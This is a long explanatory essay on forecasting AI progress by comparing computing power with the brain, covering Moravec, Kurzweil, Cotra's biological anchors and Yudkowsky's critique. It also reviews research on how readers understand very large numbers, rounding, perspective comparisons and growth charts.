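In the 1970s Moravec was a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and they disagreed about what was holding the field back. Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was trying to get a mainframe to see in three dimensions and found it far too slow to do so in real time.

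In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), McCarthy wrote that the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. A mainframe then ran very roughly a million instructions a second, so a billion times that is about 10^15 a second, which a single AI chip now exceeds. McCarthy was right that the field needed new ideas, because today's systems depend on training methods that researchers developed later. But he also thought a 1976 computer could reach human-level intelligence with a good enough program, and nothing since has supported that.

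Moravec's 1998 paper claims that AI improves at about the pace that researchers get faster hardware. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which Carlsmith quotes, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also starts from estimates of the brain's processing power, and makes the case that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of this century. Moravec's forecast of cheap brain-level machines in the 2020s was about right, going by his own figure for the brain. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to his 10^14.

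The history of AI methods gives this view some support. Epoch AI points out that researchers proposed many of today's successful designs decades ago, but they became competitive only with more computing power. In 2012 a program called AlexNet transformed image recognition using a type of network from the 1980s, trained on two gaming graphics cards.

Researchers have since measured how performance depends on training compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When model size and data grew in step, the loss followed a simple formula, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

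loss ∝ C^-0.05

Ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by about 11 per cent, and a million times the compute halves it. Results like this are called scaling laws. They hold over many orders of magnitude, so compute is unusually useful for predicting a model's loss, but they don't predict what a model with that loss will be able to do.

Moravec and Kurzweil had to assume that somebody would write the software. Carlsmith explains that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make, so a forecast that counts training compute also counts some of the difficulty of creating that software.

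### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on this idea in 2020. She asked when it would become affordable to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if many copies were running. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion to give away and wanted to know how urgent AI was.

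Cotra first estimated how much training compute such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020. Taking the human brain as her guide, she asked how much computation it had taken to "train" one. The question has no single answer, and she used six, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI gives these middle estimates and weights:

| Anchor | Training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
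| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All computation by animals with neurons during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

At Carlsmith's best guess, a brain does 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra's middle estimate for that anchor is ten thousand times higher. She raised it partly because machines that people build tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature. Another reason was that the low figure implied a substantial chance that training runs as large as those companies had already completed would produce transformative AI, but none had done so.

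The brain-sized networks carry 65 per cent of the weight. For these, the calculation is:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. If a model uses 1,000 times a brain's FLOP/s but reads 1,000 times as fast as a person, it does as much computing per subjective second as a brain does in one second. Scaling laws give the number of examples a network of a given size needs.

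Cotra named the length of an example as her largest source of uncertainty. She called it the effective horizon length, meaning roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but a model learning to run a long project might get feedback only at the end. She allowed anything from one second to 10^9 seconds (32 years), a range of nine orders of magnitude, compared with four for Carlsmith's range.

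Cotra then projected when a company could afford the training run. She assumed that hardware prices would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest country. The model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median date to 2050.

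### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought it was a mistake to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the computing power of machines and brains. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that nobody would expect human-level AI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute.

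The analogy with electrical power doesn't settle the matter, because AI models improve in a regular way with more computation, whereas more power helps only by allowing more computation. But these scaling laws relate one neural network to another. Yudkowsky's objection is about comparing a brain with a network, and no such law covers that comparison.

He also broke the arrival date down into three unknowns: how much computing power will be available, how fast knowledge of AI will grow, and how much computing power human-level AI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph but not the third, which falls as knowledge grows. In his view, Moravec had worked hard on the unknown he could measure and then treated the answer as if it covered the other two.

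Yudkowsky was confident that a well-designed machine could match a mind with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons are slow. A typical one fires at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a brain does in a fraction of a second can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence, and the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A fast chip can do 1,000 parallel steps one after another, but 1,000 slow processors can't always replace one fast one, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Some tasks may therefore take more computation in a brain than in a computer.

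Cotra had partly anticipated this. Her model estimates when one brute-force route to transformative AI will become affordable. Because somebody might find a cheaper route first, she saw reasons to treat the result as a loose upper limit on how long transformative AI would take. She also thought the model overestimated the chances of it arriving in the near term, when other obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. Yudkowsky replied that the result is an upper limit only if the brute-force route works. He suspected that scaling up the exact design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stall not far beyond GPT-3's level.

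### How the forecast looks in 2026

The scaling didn't stall. Models descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond it, though they also use newer training methods, so this isn't quite the test Yudkowsky described. By early 2026, as Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no new approach had replaced neural networks and the scaling laws had mostly held. But Cotra's median of 2050 already looked about twenty years too late, and Yudkowsky, who had expected AI sooner, seemed closer on the date.

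The main error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve, which had little to do with brains. John Crox compared the forecasts with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her projections for spending and hardware prices were close, but each year algorithms became three times as efficient, when she had expected a gain of about 30 per cent.

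Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They found that the computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on general abilities. Later work found instead that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have a lot to discover. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

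The forecast date depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 3.6-fold growth a year, training compute would reach that anchor in roughly 21 years, in 2041, and at 10.7-fold in about 11 years, in 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave weight to higher anchors. When Crox put the observed rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

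The brain estimate matters much less. At the observed growth rate, a tenfold change in the training requirement moves the date by about one year. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result. He couldn't tell whether the method had worked or had just been lucky. That is hard to settle because a weighted average of figures spread over 13 orders of magnitude was always likely to land in the middle, and nobody can check the training requirement until someone trains such a model.

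The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain have a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people were saying at the time. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Moravec's record is harder to score because in 1999 he changed his forecast from 2010 to 2040. The two dates are so far apart that one would look reasonable under most outcomes.

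Growth since 2020 only partly supports Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace. Each year, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Better algorithms therefore account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Some of that share may depend on hardware, since researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

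### When computing power is good evidence of ability

Compute predicts ability best among models of the same type, a comparison that requires no estimate of the brain's computing power. If two language models come from the same period and use similar data and methods, the one with 100 times the training compute will almost certainly be better, and researchers can use scaling laws to predict how much lower its loss will be.

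Even then, interpreting the figure requires knowing the year of training. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run in 2025 is equivalent to one in 2022 that used 27 times as much compute. Training compute also became a less complete predictor of ability around 2024, when companies began to release models that do much more computation while they answer a question. Two models with the same training compute can now perform very differently depending on how long each works on a problem.

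Computing power is a much weaker guide to ability across different types of system. Deep Blue had thousands of times the computing power of a phone that played chess at a similar level, and neither could recognise a photograph.

One machine passing one estimate of the brain's computing power is the weakest kind of evidence that computers have matched the brain. The fastest supercomputers took sixteen years, from 2002 to 2018, to get from the bottom of Carlsmith's range of estimates to the top, so a newspaper could have announced a match in any of those years. Most such announcements also leave out the computation needed to train the machine, because they compare its speed with that of a brain that has already learned its skills.

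The AI Futures Project has stopped using the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI requires. It now extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which it considers better evidence.

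## How readers understand very large numbers, and what helps them

Readers have to make sense of a very large number before they can judge a claim about how many exaFLOPS a data centre has or how many brains it equals. Many adults can't reliably make sense of even millions and billions, and one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.

### Where people put a million

Psychologists often test people's sense of number by asking them to place a number on a line labelled only at its ends. The left end might be a thousand and the right end a billion. A billion is a thousand millions, so on a metre-long line, a million belongs one millimetre from the left end.

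Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. About half placed them correctly. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway along, where 500 million belongs, but spaced the numbers correctly within each half of the line. They seemed to treat "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" as equally spaced.

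People who think this way can see that 800 million is far more than 2 million, because both numbers fall within the same step. But 980 million comes at the end of one step and 2 billion at the start of the next, so the two look almost the same. According to the science magazine Nautilus, many participants treated them as nearly identical, and about 35 per cent of people used equal steps. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40 per cent made this kind of error. The samples were not large, so the true share is uncertain. Landy also found that writing out the zeros didn't help, and his unpublished work suggests that powers of ten can confuse people even more.

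Scale words also affect people who answer accurately. In *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2016) found that most or all participants' answers jumped suddenly near the points where the scale word changes, such as a billion. The 2013 results had suggested that only a minority divided the line into categories. Accurate people exaggerated the differences between numbers in the same category, while inaccurate people moved their answers towards the middle of the category.

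People don't always have trouble with large numbers. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, gave 592 German speakers a number line ending at either 1,000 or 100 million, and both groups did equally well. They suggest that people may have ignored the zeros at the end of the numbers, or that the task was easier than Landy's because his line ran to a billion. The second explanation seems likelier. On a line from zero to 100 million, 99 per cent of the numbers are above a million, so people rarely had to compare numbers with different scale words, such as "thousand" and "million".

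### Telling large amounts apart

People who misplace large numbers on a line also tend to misjudge public policy. In the 2013 study, those who used equal steps were more optimistic about largely ineffective policies in imaginary scenarios. Guay and colleagues asked students to rate the impact of real budget cuts, such as a $58 billion cut set against a $1.33 trillion deficit. Among students whose placements were off by more than a fifth of the line, 30 per cent rated a cut of about 5 per cent as "large" or "huge", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the more accurate students.

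Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues tested whether people respond to the size of large sums in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (2022). In March 2020 they told some participants that Congress had passed a Covid-19 relief package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion. They asked others to consider a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. In both cases the larger sum was 20 times the smaller. The 392 participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the measure would deal with the economic damage. The larger payment scored about 36 points more than the smaller one, but the larger package scored only about 10 points more. An older theory holds that people sense numbers by their ratios, so the two gaps should have been about equal. Sensitivity seems to fall faster than this theory predicts as numbers grow.

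Their other experiments made the numbers smaller without changing the facts. In one, 401 people saw the costs of eight government programmes either as national totals or per head, so that $3 billion became $10. They then ranked the programmes from memory, with a reward for accuracy. Guessing would put 14 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order on average. People who saw national totals got 17.9 right on average, and people who saw costs per head got 19.2.

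Costs per head might be easier because they are familiar, so Boyce-Jacino and colleagues repeated the test with an unfamiliar unit, the "capitol dome". Each dome was worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol, so a $1 billion programme cost 50 domes. This worked about as well as costs per head, with 19.9 pairs right against 18.3 for national totals. In the last experiment, people chose which of two programmes to fund, and picked the cheaper one 69 per cent of the time when they saw costs per head and 63 per cent when they saw totals. The gains were small but appeared every time.

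### PetaFLOPS and exaFLOPS

None of these experiments used computing speeds, so applying their results to AI hardware is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. The prefixes tera, peta, exa and zetta form the same kind of list as million, billion and trillion, but they are less familiar, and many readers may not know their order.

Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at 50 petaFLOPS, a rack of 72 chips at 3.6 exaFLOPS and a 100-megawatt data centre of 40,000 chips at 2 zettaFLOPS. A reader who treats the prefixes as equal steps would wrongly place the rack about midway between the chip and the data centre. The digits add to the confusion, because they fall from 50 to 3.6 to 2 as the machines get bigger.

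Using one prefix throughout would probably help, since people compare numbers well when the scale word is the same. The three machines would then be listed as 0.05, 3.6 and 2,000 exaFLOPS. This helps only readers who see the figures together, because a single figure is still as hard to picture.

Treating words like "million" and "billion" as equal steps may also explain why thousandfold mistakes get into print, such as the *Scientific American* headline about LineShine. To many people, the wrong word probably looks only slightly off. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues give a similar example from politics, in which Joe Biden, then US president, described a $750 million programme as costing almost $800 billion.

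Exponents could mislead readers in the same way. Someone unused to the notation may notice only that 13 and 17, the exponents at the two ends of Carlsmith's range, are close together.

### Rounding

The simplest remedy is to use fewer digits. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) showed 1,047 people three short news stories containing six key numbers. Some people saw exact figures, such as 28,752 successful applicants out of 41,282. Others saw each figure rounded to its first digit, here 30,000 out of 40,000. Everyone then tried to recall the numbers and work something out from them, such as the percentage of applicants who got in.

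Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was within 10 per cent of the exact figure, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. People who saw rounded figures still did much better than those who saw exact ones.

| Task | Right after exact numbers | Right after round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a number | 49% | 68% |
| Working something out from the numbers | 27% | 60% |

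Rounding changed the figures in the test by less than 10 per cent, so the test doesn't show that heavier rounding is harmless. The researchers also surveyed 72 people about numbers of different lengths, and about 80 per cent were happy with two or three digits, as in "5.3 million" or "5.25 million". El Capitan's 1.809 exaFLOPS could therefore be rounded to 1.8 without bothering most readers.

Estimates of the brain's computing power need rounding because extra digits can make a rough estimate look like a measurement. Ma and Guo's highest figure, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, has three significant digits, although the method behind it could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

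Rounding is less help in remembering how many zeros a number has. Many of the worst errors in the recall test had the right first digit but the wrong number of digits, so that 40,108 became 4,000 or 400,000. Errors of 100 per cent or more were half as common among readers of round numbers. With AI hardware, the scale matters far more than the digits, because someone who remembers "1.8" but forgets whether it was petaFLOPS or exaFLOPS could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

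### Perspective sentences

A writer can also add a short sentence that restates the number in familiar terms. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, called such sentences perspectives and collected them from members of the public. One number, from a *New York Times* report, was the almost 300 million firearms that Americans own. The perspective people rated most helpful restated this as about one firearm for every person in the United States.

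Barrio and colleagues tested perspective sentences, which put a number in context, in three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 people. The sentences made people better at recalling numbers they had read, estimating numbers they hadn't read, and noticing when someone had altered a number.

Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, tested which comparisons work best in experiments with more than 1,000 people. One of their examples is that 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas. Every way they tried of choosing a comparison left people with smaller errors than no comparison, and the benefit lasted six weeks. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, later used the method for the areas of countries, with mixed results. As Nautilus pointed out, many Americans know roughly how big Texas is, so it helps them to learn that Afghanistan is about the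 same size. Fewer have a feel for Nevada, so describing Argentina as ten Nevadas is less useful.

Analogies can also help readers understand more abstract quantities. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) compared a treatment's effect with something familiar, such as the height difference between people of different ages. These analogies could correct readers' misunderstandings as well as a precise statistical statement did.

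Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (*Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, 2023) studied which sentences writers would use. They produced three perspectives for each of a set of dollar amounts from news articles: the amount per person in the United States, a comparison suggested by members of the public, and one that a program matched to the topic. For a $100 million cut in military spending, these were about 30 cents per person, the cost of a high-end private jet, and about 0.01 per cent of the military budget.

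Sixty-two people then acted as editors. They chose the amount per person 24 per cent of the time, the topical comparison 24 per cent and the public's suggestion 17 per cent, and added nothing in the remaining 35 per cent. The larger the sum, the more often they chose the amount per person. What people like to add to an article may differ from what helps its readers. An earlier tool by Jessica Hullman and colleagues compared weights and lengths with everyday objects. Its users found it helpful, but according to Nguyen and colleagues it did not reliably make people's estimates more accurate, perhaps because the comparisons took effort to interpret. Cao and colleagues describe the results of the same work more favourably.

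### Guessing first and then seeing the answer

Practice can improve people's sense of scale. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues (2017) studied university students in an introductory geology course. In their first experiment, 49 students drew ten timelines, each a metre long. The first covered the student's own life and the last covered the Earth's 4.6 billion years. On each one, they marked where all the earlier timelines would begin. Another 58 students did an ordinary exercise on layers of rock. A month later, the students who had drawn the timelines were less likely to misplace events by billions of years, but no more likely to pick the timeline that was exactly right.

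The exercise took an hour and a half, so Resnick and colleagues designed a shorter one that took about 30 seconds in each of ten lectures. Geology textbooks usually squeeze the Earth's first four billion years into a small part of their time charts. The teacher showed one of these charts beside a blank line drawn to scale, asked the students to guess where a period belonged on the line, and then showed them the answer.

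At the end of the course, the students placed numbers on lines 173.5 millimetres long. Across all the classes, the average error was about 12 millimetres on a line that ran to 542 million and about 23 millimetres on one that ran to 4.6 billion. Among the students who had practised guessing, the error on the 4.6 billion line fell to about the same level as on the 542 million line.

In a parallel course, the teacher showed students the chart and the correct line side by side without asking them to guess. These students placed numbers no better than students from an earlier term who had seen only the usual chart, and they did worse on the exam. The two courses had different teachers, and the comparison groups came from an earlier term, so the guessing may not account for the whole difference. But the results suggest that showing students a correct picture is not enough on its own to help them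 place numbers accurately.

Guay and colleagues asked students to imagine a billion bacteria side by side along a five-foot string and to shade the part that a million would cover. On average the students shaded nearly 10 per cent of the string, about 15 centimetres. The correct answer is about 1.5 millimetres. The instructor then had them fold the string in half to mark 500 million, and explained that they should have shaded only one five-hundredth of that half.

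Half of the 52 students did the exercise, which took about ten minutes. Both groups got better at placing numbers on a line, so taking the test was useful practice. Only the students who had used the string changed their minds about the budget cuts. They rated the impact three-quarters of a standard deviation lower, a large change, and still rated it lower eight weeks later.

Newspaper readers won't do an exercise that needs a piece of string, but an online article could ask them to guess how many of last year's chips would match a new data centre's computing power before showing the answer.

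### Two true statements of the same facts

Even a clear number depends on what the writer chooses to count. Bogard, West and Fox (2026) studied this in nine experiments with 3,599 American adults, reported in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*. The wealthiest tenth of Americans hold about three times as much wealth as everyone else put together. The average person in that tenth also holds about 27 times as much as the average person outside it, because there are nine times as many people outside.

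In the first experiment, 391 people saw the wealth distribution of an unnamed country. Support for redistribution was 56 per cent when the figures gave each group's total wealth and more than 70 per cent when they gave the average wealth within each group. People seem to compare the amounts without allowing enough for the sizes of the groups. Bogard and colleagues also checked 2,958 newspaper articles from 2020 that mentioned economic inequality, and found that 62 per cent used group totals.

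Computing power can also be given as a total or as a share per person. At Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, China's AI computing capacity of 2.185 zettaFLOPS equals about 2.2 million brains. Divided among 1.4 billion people, it comes to about 1.6 teraFLOPS each, or roughly one 640th of a brain. The total sounds like the population of a large city, while the share sounds like almost nothing. The total is fairer in an article about how large a job the hardware could do, and the share is fairer in one about how much AI each resident could use.

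A training run can also sound quite different depending on whether a writer describes it as thousands of years of work for one brain or a few months of work for thousands of brains. Nobody has tested how readers respond to these versions, but the results for wealth suggest that they would respond differently to each.

### Whether "equal to N brains" is a good perspective sentence

"El Capitan equals 1,800 brains" looks like a perspective sentence, because it replaces an unfamiliar unit with something every reader has. The capitol dome experiment gives some reason to think this could help. If every article used the same brain estimate, readers might more easily remember which of two machines is faster. But any fixed unit would do that equally well, including Epoch AI's H100 equivalents. The advantage also shrinks as machines grow, since people find numbers as large as "2 million brains" difficult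 too.

Readers can know which of two machines is bigger, but to judge how big either one is, they need a sense of the unit. When Cao and colleagues collected comparisons from the public, they asked people how familiar they were with the specific quantity, such as a jet's price, rather than with the jet. Almost everybody knows what a car is, for example, but one car may cost $15,000 and another more than $100,000. Other people then looked up the true figure, and the researchers kept a comparison only if at least three people had checked it and the median answer was within 20 per cent of the stated amount. Of 145 suggestions, 34 passed.

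The brain is a poor reference point for computing power. People know what a brain is, but hardly anyone has a feel for its speed in FLOP/s, and someone who looked it up would find published figures many orders of magnitude apart. Resnick and colleagues make a similar point about a popular way of teaching geological time, which maps the Earth's history onto the Eiffel Tower and doesn't work well for students who don't know how tall the tower is. Unlike the brain's speed, though, the tower's height has a single answer that students can look up.

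Carlsmith's range extends a hundredfold above and below his best guess. If people were equally unsure about the area of Texas, they would think it could be about as small as Delaware or could cover nearly half of the Earth's land, and comparing Afghanistan to Texas would not help them understand Afghanistan's size. Ordinary people do much better with quantities they know something about. When Kreis and colleagues asked 286 people to estimate the populations of various countries, a typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

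By Carlsmith's figures, El Capitan has the computing power of between 18 and 180,000 brains. Giving the whole range would be honest, but readers would learn very little from it about how fast El Capitan is.

Comparisons with time are safer, because everyone agrees on the length of a day. The mathematician Steven Strogatz explains large numbers by pointing out that a million seconds is nearly 12 days and a billion seconds is almost 32 years. This method is not enough on its own for computing speeds. One person doing a calculation every second would take 32 million years to match one second of a petaFLOPS machine and 32 billion years to match one second of an exaFLOPS machine, so readers again have to grasp the difference between a million and a billion.

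Suleyman's comparison with everyone on Earth calculating together solves this problem. Humanity would need about a day and a half to match one second of work by the petaFLOPS machine, and about four years for the exaFLOPS machine. The world's population is also a large number, but people know it to within a few per cent, and the answers are in days and years.

A writer who wants to mention the brain can also reverse the comparison and say that, by one estimate, a brain does about as much computing as a single H100 chip. The chip's speed is known, so readers can use it to understand the brain's. The words "by one estimate" then apply to the brain's speed, which is the uncertain figure.

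## How readers understand charts of growing computing power

A ratio such as "2 million brains" describes one machine at one time, while a chart can also give a forecast. Readers can follow a rising curve to a line marked "human brain" and read off a year. The best-known example is Kurzweil's *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, from *The Singularity Is Near*, which plots how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. Dots stand for real machines, and a curve through them continues into the future. Horizontal lines mark the estimated computing power of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains combined.

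### What each part of the chart assumes

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so growth at a constant yearly percentage appears as a straight line. Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) includes a similar chart, on which each major division stands for a thousandfold increase. By his figures, the computing that $1,000 buys rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. The doubling time fell from four years to two, so the line bends upwards.

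Kurzweil fitted a "double exponential", a curve whose growth rate also grows. Foresight Institute's *Progress in computational power*, a redrawn version of the chart, invites readers to try a straight line and see that it doesn't fit. But extending the curve into the future assumes that growth will keep speeding up. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an update of the chart, reports that computing per dollar had doubled every year for the previous 35 years. Epoch AI's figures show slower growth. Its *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives doubling times of 2.07 years for the chips that AI researchers typically use and 2.95 years for the top chips of each period, and its *Chip performance per dollar* gives 1.7 years since 2023.

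The points on a chart depend on which machines its author picks. *Moore's Law over 125 years* plots the best machines of each period, whereas Epoch AI averages all the AI chips that companies bought, weighted by spending. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles), while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12. At the current pace, a chart of the best chips would reach any given level more than two years before a chart of average ones.

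Charts of computing power per dollar also depend on how the price is measured. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. The Foresight Institute version shows what $1,000 buys in 1999 dollars, equivalent to nearly $2,000 in 2025. That difference alone moves the date when the line crosses an estimate for the brain by about a year and a half.

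The horizontal lines are estimates, but they look as definite as the dots. The book's mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, the top of the range of 10^14 to 10^16 that Kurzweil used. It then multiplies by ten billion people to get 10^26 for the human race, so any error in the first figure carries over. The insect and mouse lines also need a rule for comparing species. When researchers scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, the choice of rule alone changed the answer a thousandfold.

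### How far the crossing date moves

Carlsmith's range would turn the human line into a band from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A rising curve would enter the band at the bottom and leave it at the top many years later. The band covers four orders of magnitude, and each takes log2(10), or about 3.32, doublings:

years to cross the band = 4 × 3.32 × doubling time = 13.3 × doubling time

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years to cross the band |
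|---|---|---|
| 1 year | *Moore's Law over 125 years* | 13 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's 2024 book | 18 |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, since 2023 | 23 |
| 2 years | A common rule of thumb | 27 |
| 2.95 years | Epoch AI, earlier figure for top chips | 39 |

Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the current doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, so crossing the band would take 19 to 31 years. Growth has also been uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year, and at that pace the crossing would take nearly 160 years. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and at that pace the crossing would take 13 years. A forecast based on a short stretch of the curve can therefore be very wrong.

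Epoch AI's figures also give rough dates. Dividing 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar by 8 gives the speed per dollar for 8-bit numbers, the precision Carlsmith guessed would be enough to model a neuron. On that basis, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. The table assumes a constant doubling time of 1.7 years.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Where it comes from | $1,000 of AI chips reaches it in about |
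|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 2019 |
| 10^14 | Kurzweil's lower figure | 2025 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's best guess | 2030 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil's appendix | 2036 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 2042 |

The earliest date comes from projecting a recent rate backwards, but it fits Carlsmith's 2020 price of $1,000 for roughly 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's two figures for the brain are 11 years apart.

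Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, complains that defenders of the chart admit the brain labels may be misplaced but say this shifts the dates by only a year or two. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the brain estimate shifts the dates by two years. Carlsmith's range allows for a hundredfold error in either direction, which would shift them by 11 years each way. Piekniewski also doubts that brains belong on the chart at all, which is a question about ability rather than arithmetic.

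The logarithmic axis makes this uncertainty look small. On Moravec's chart, the band would be only one and a third divisions deep.

### How people extend a growth curve

Even when a chart is correct, readers have to imagine where the curve goes next, and most people badly underestimate compounding growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in an experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), 90 per cent of participants gave estimates below half the right answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

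A follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, shows how large the error is. Suppose an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 in 1980. The 1975 answers fitted a simple formula, where b is the true growth rate (here 1), β is the share of it that people take into account, and α is a number that varies between individuals:

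prediction = last value × (α × e^(β × b))^(years ahead)

For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α set to 1, the formula gives about 400 for the numbers and 180 for the graph.

A longer record, such as the century of dots on Kurzweil's chart, may not help readers much. Another paper from the same line of research has its finding as its title, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots by pointing to a place on the chart or giving a number. People extended straight trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the dots were scattered around the curve, as Kurzweil's are.

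Readers can underestimate growth in computing if they overlook compounding. Epoch AI's current figure for growth in computing performance per dollar is 49 per cent a year, which would multiply performance per dollar by about 54 in ten years. Someone who adds 49 per cent of the starting value each year would expect it to multiply by only about six.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

A logarithmic axis should help readers, because it shows exponential growth as a straight line and people extend straight lines well. Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic, when newspapers and governments published both linear and logarithmic charts. The experiments used data on infections and deaths, so applying their results to computing power is an inference.

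In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the American COVID-19 death toll on either a linear or a logarithmic chart (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. With the linear chart, 84 per cent answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent with the logarithmic chart. Some people might have known the answer from the news, so they repeated the question with an imaginary infection. Their regression results imply that about 92 per cent of the linear group and 10 per cent of the logarithmic group answered correctly.

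They also asked both groups to forecast the total one week later, which turned out to be 54,256. The average forecast was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group. The groups were about equally confident in their answers. The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but its support for closing them was weaker.

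In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, an article about their experiment, Romano and colleagues urge the media to use linear charts or at least show both. A reader replied that all the questions were about change over a week, which is easy to judge from a slope, and that a forecast four weeks ahead might have favoured the logarithmic chart. Romano and colleagues answered that they could not rule this out.

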